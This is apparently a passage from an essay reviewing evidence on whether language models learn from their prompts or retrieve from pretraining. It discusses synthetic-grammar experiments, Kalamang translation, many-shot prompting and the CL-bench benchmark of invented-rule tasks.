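Here D is the length of the task's description and Rₙ is the extra length needed to say "do this n times". In a language with a simple way of making lists, Rₙ hardly grows as n increases. If the whole expression came to 10, the predictor would be wrong on at most 10 per cent of the first 100 prompts and at most 1 per cent of the first 1,000. More complicated tasks have a larger D and may need more demonstrations, but the predictor eventually learns them.

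The theorem therefore applies to a task that did not occur in the training text, as long as the grammar can express it. The grammar can express any new combination of familiar operations. A task that requires an operation missing from the grammar still has a prior of zero, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The theory also explains why writing out intermediate results helps. If the demonstrations show both steps of a two-step task, the errors on each step depend only on the description of that step, much as in the earlier bound for combined subtasks. An explanation placed after the answer does not have this benefit, because the predictor has already had to do both steps at once.

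Hahn and Goyal tested the idea on transformers with up to 85 million parameters. They invented a world of 30 objects and 10 functions that each turn one object into another, and generated 500 million tokens of text about it in several ways. Models trained on text from short random programs, with loops and conditions, could apply a function from examples almost perfectly. They also did well on other tasks with short descriptions, and better than chance on harder ones that required sorting pairs into two classes. Models trained on plain lists of inputs and outputs could do only the task in the lists. Models trained on text generated by five hidden Markov models, similar to the text Xie and colleagues used, could do none of the tasks.

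Hahn and Goyal report that the models could combine two functions that never occurred in the same training program when a prompt required it. But Tong and colleagues' small transformers could not chain three known operations unless the prompt spelled out the steps. The training text probably explains the difference, since Tong and colleagues trained their models on single operations, while Hahn and Goyal's random programs regularly combined operations. Models may have to learn to combine operations during training.

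### Words, idioms and a language found only in the prompt

In all these tests the prompt supplies a rule. A prompt can also supply facts, and it is much easier to be confident that the pretraining text did not contain particular facts than that it did not contain a rule.

Made-up words are the simplest case. In 2020, Brown and colleagues defined some for GPT-3, such as "farduddle", which meant to jump up and down very fast, and the model used them sensibly in new sentences. The invented idiom about winking at pringles is similar. In both cases, though, the model only has to treat the new expression as it would treat the words that define it.

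Learning a whole language from a prompt is much harder. Kalamang, spoken in eastern Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a Kalamang grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and had them translate between Kalamang and English. They scored the results with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one in short sequences of characters. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

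The French experiments of Reynolds and McDonell could not test this. A book's worth of material evidently can teach a model some of a language, though a few sentence pairs cannot. If the model could only select among languages it already knew, it would not have had this one to select.

In 2024, Aycock and colleagues separated the Kalamang grammar book's translated example sentences from its explanations of the grammar, and found that almost all of the improvement came from the sentences. This is evidence against the view that a model learns a rule from an explanation and then applies it. It doesn't support the claim that demonstrations teach nothing, because the translated sentences are demonstrations and contained words that the model could not have seen before.

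Longer context windows have also let researchers use far more demonstrations. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of them, and it performed much better on many kinds of task than it did with the usual handful. With enough demonstrations, the model could learn to follow flipped labels and to compute functions of many numerical inputs.

Under the latent-task formula, extra demonstrations should stop helping once the task is clear. Gains that continue into hundreds of demonstrations are therefore hard to explain, unless the model is choosing among a great many nearly identical tasks. We would expect such gains from learning, but also from copying, because a larger set is more likely to include a demonstration that closely resembles the new input.

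### A benchmark made of invented rules

The most systematic test of this kind is CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University published in February. It has 500 contexts, each a document or collection of documents, and 1,899 tasks that a model can do only by using the context provided. The contexts average about 10,000 tokens. Specialists wrote them, and each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to produce. Some contexts are entirely invented, such as the legal system of a country that doesn't exist, including its precedents. Others alter real material or draw on very recent or obscure sources.

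A model solved less than 1 per cent of the tasks without the context. This is a useful check because the training text might still have contained obscure sources.

One context is the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that is not in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its safe alternative left out the drone's number, its destination, and the airspace request that the manual requires, so it failed two of the four criteria.

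A second model grades each answer against a list of criteria, 16.6 per task on average, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them. At launch, the ten models tested solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 solved the most, 23.7 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1 per cent.

These scores sound worse than they are. If a model met each criterion with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it would solve

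0.9^16.6 ≈ 0.17

of the tasks, or about 17 per cent. Criteria for the same answer are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but results on a companion benchmark show the same thing. CL-bench Life has 405 tasks based on material such as group chats and fitness logs. In Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Answer*, four recent models, including GPT-6-Luna, solved only 14.6 per cent of these tasks when they answered directly. Yet they met 81 per cent of the criteria that the final request largely spelled out and 67 per cent of the rest.

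Many of the failures were oversights. In one task, a user pasted in fifty chess games and mentioned being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asked which moves would have been better, and all four models answered in chess notation, even though they hardly needed to learn anything new to avoid it.

The latest published scores for CL-bench itself are somewhat higher. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 27 September 2026) reports 27.6 per cent for Hy4-preview and 27.0 for Kimi-K3. It omits the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it probably understates what the best systems can do. Dou and colleagues did not collect a human score for comparison, partly because the experts who wrote the contexts could not fairly take the test.

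The contexts seem to contain enough information. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traces 95.5 per cent of the criteria it checked to something in the task or context, and classes only 0.4 per cent as impossible to derive. Models also do better when they first put the material into a more usable form. In *From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models wrote down the rules and procedures in a context and practised on questions they wrote themselves. With these notes in the prompt, GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.1 to 25.8 per cent. Everything in the notes was already in the context, so the model had been failing to use what it was given.

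The successes matter more than the failures for the retrieval view. Even a model that scores 20 per cent has answered hundreds of questions about invented laws, products and games in enough detail to satisfy every criterion, and it could not have found those answers in its training text.

### New facts and old procedures

A defender of retrieval can reply, as with invented words, that only the facts in the prompt are new, not the procedure for using them. The web is full of court judgments that apply a statute to a case, forum posts that apply a manual to a broken printer, and textbook exercises in translating with a glossary. A model could have learned from these how to consult a rule book, so the prompt would only have to trigger that procedure and supply the rules. Dou and colleagues similarly hold that the knowledge in CL-bench is new but that the model already has the reasoning ability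 to use it.

The reply is probably true, but it gives up most of what made the retrieval view distinctive. In the latent-task formula, pretraining fixes p(answer | query, task). Once the task is "apply the rules above", that is no longer possible, because the right answer depends on what the rules are. The term has to become

p(answer | query, task, rules in the prompt)

and most of the work now happens inside it. Selecting the task is the easy part, since any reader can see that a request to decide a case under the law of a fictional country calls for applying that law.

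The pretraining support also no longer limits which tasks the model can do. A routine that can follow any rules it is given can carry out tasks that nobody has thought of yet. The retrieval view then no longer predicts that a model will fail on a rule foreign to its training text, and that prediction was the clearest difference between retrieval and learning.

It also becomes hard to say what would count as learning. A lawyer who moves abroad uses habits of reading statutes from law school to master the new country's law. Most people would say that the lawyer has learned the new law, even if they knew where the habits came from.

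The reply still makes one testable prediction. If models depend on routines from pretraining, they should do best on tasks that call for a routine that was common in pretraining. Results on CL-bench fit this reasonably well. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks that involved finding and applying explicit legal provisions, but most solved fewer than 15 per cent of those based on an unfamiliar mathematical system. Models also scored about six points lower on tasks that required working out a law from data or acting within a simulated environment than on the rest. But people also find it harder to discover a law than to apply one, so the differences may not be due to how common the routines were in pretraining.

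The AllSpark Team's training experiment is better evidence, because it changed the amount of practice. The team took 3,515 public documents, including technical standards and court opinions, and had a model rewrite them with different names and numbers to stop models from answering from memory. On one well-known technical standard, a model answered every question correctly without the document, but scored almost zero after the standard was rewritten. The team kept only questions that a strong model could answer with the document and mostly could not answer without it. They then trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 such questions with worked answers.

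The model's score on CL-bench rose from 13.7 to 22.8 per cent, and further training with rewards raised it to 24.6, slightly above the 23.9 of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Its scores on tests of general knowledge stayed flat or fell a little. The training had evidently improved how the model used a document, without teaching it the facts in the benchmark. The first stage of training also raised its score from 47.4 to 63.8 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

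Some of this may have other causes. The team chose documents to match 16 of the benchmark's 18 subject areas, and the worked answers came from the much larger Qwen model, so the smaller one may have learned to reason better in general. Still, practice in using unfamiliar documents made the model better at using other unfamiliar documents, which supports the claim that the procedure comes from training. The model also takes more from its prompt as the procedure improves, so this is not evidence that the model learns nothing from its prompt.

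### What each kind of retrieval cannot explain

These results count against some of the five readings of the retrieval view more than others. For each reading, the table gives a kind of result that would contradict it and the closest result so far.

| What the model retrieves | A result that would contradict it | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A memorized passage | A correct answer that appears nowhere in the training text | Copied strings of random tokens; rulings under invented laws |
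| A word pattern | Answers that consistently go against the usual associations of the words | Large models that follow flipped labels |
| A whole task | Success on a task that never occurred in the training text | LLaMA-2 with "por" and "Ne", if new labels make a new task |
| A combination of known tasks | Success on a task with a part that the training text lacked | Small transformers that fit slopes outside their training set |
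| A general procedure for learning | Learning from a prompt without any pretraining | None |

Experiments of this kind could hardly give stronger evidence against retrieval of memorized passages or word patterns as a general explanation of in-context learning. Retrieval of whole tasks remains a possible explanation only if the definition of a task is broad enough to let the prompt supply the labels or the contents of a rule book.

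Nobody has properly tested the combination reading in a large model. A researcher would have to list the parts a model knows and the ways it may join them, then find a task that needs something else. The scrambled reviews came close to such a task, because if LLaMA-2 had succeeded on them, it would have been hard to name the familiar tasks it was combining. A defender of the reading might still have suggested deciphering codes, which the web also explains. The regression experiments avoid this difficulty, but they use small networks trained only on regression.

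The last reading would be in doubt only if a network with random weights could learn a task from its prompt. The results with scrambled reviews rule out a procedure that weighs tokens as logistic regression does, and the word-matching test rules out one that fits a line as well as gradient descent does, but each result is compatible with many other procedures that a model might have learned.
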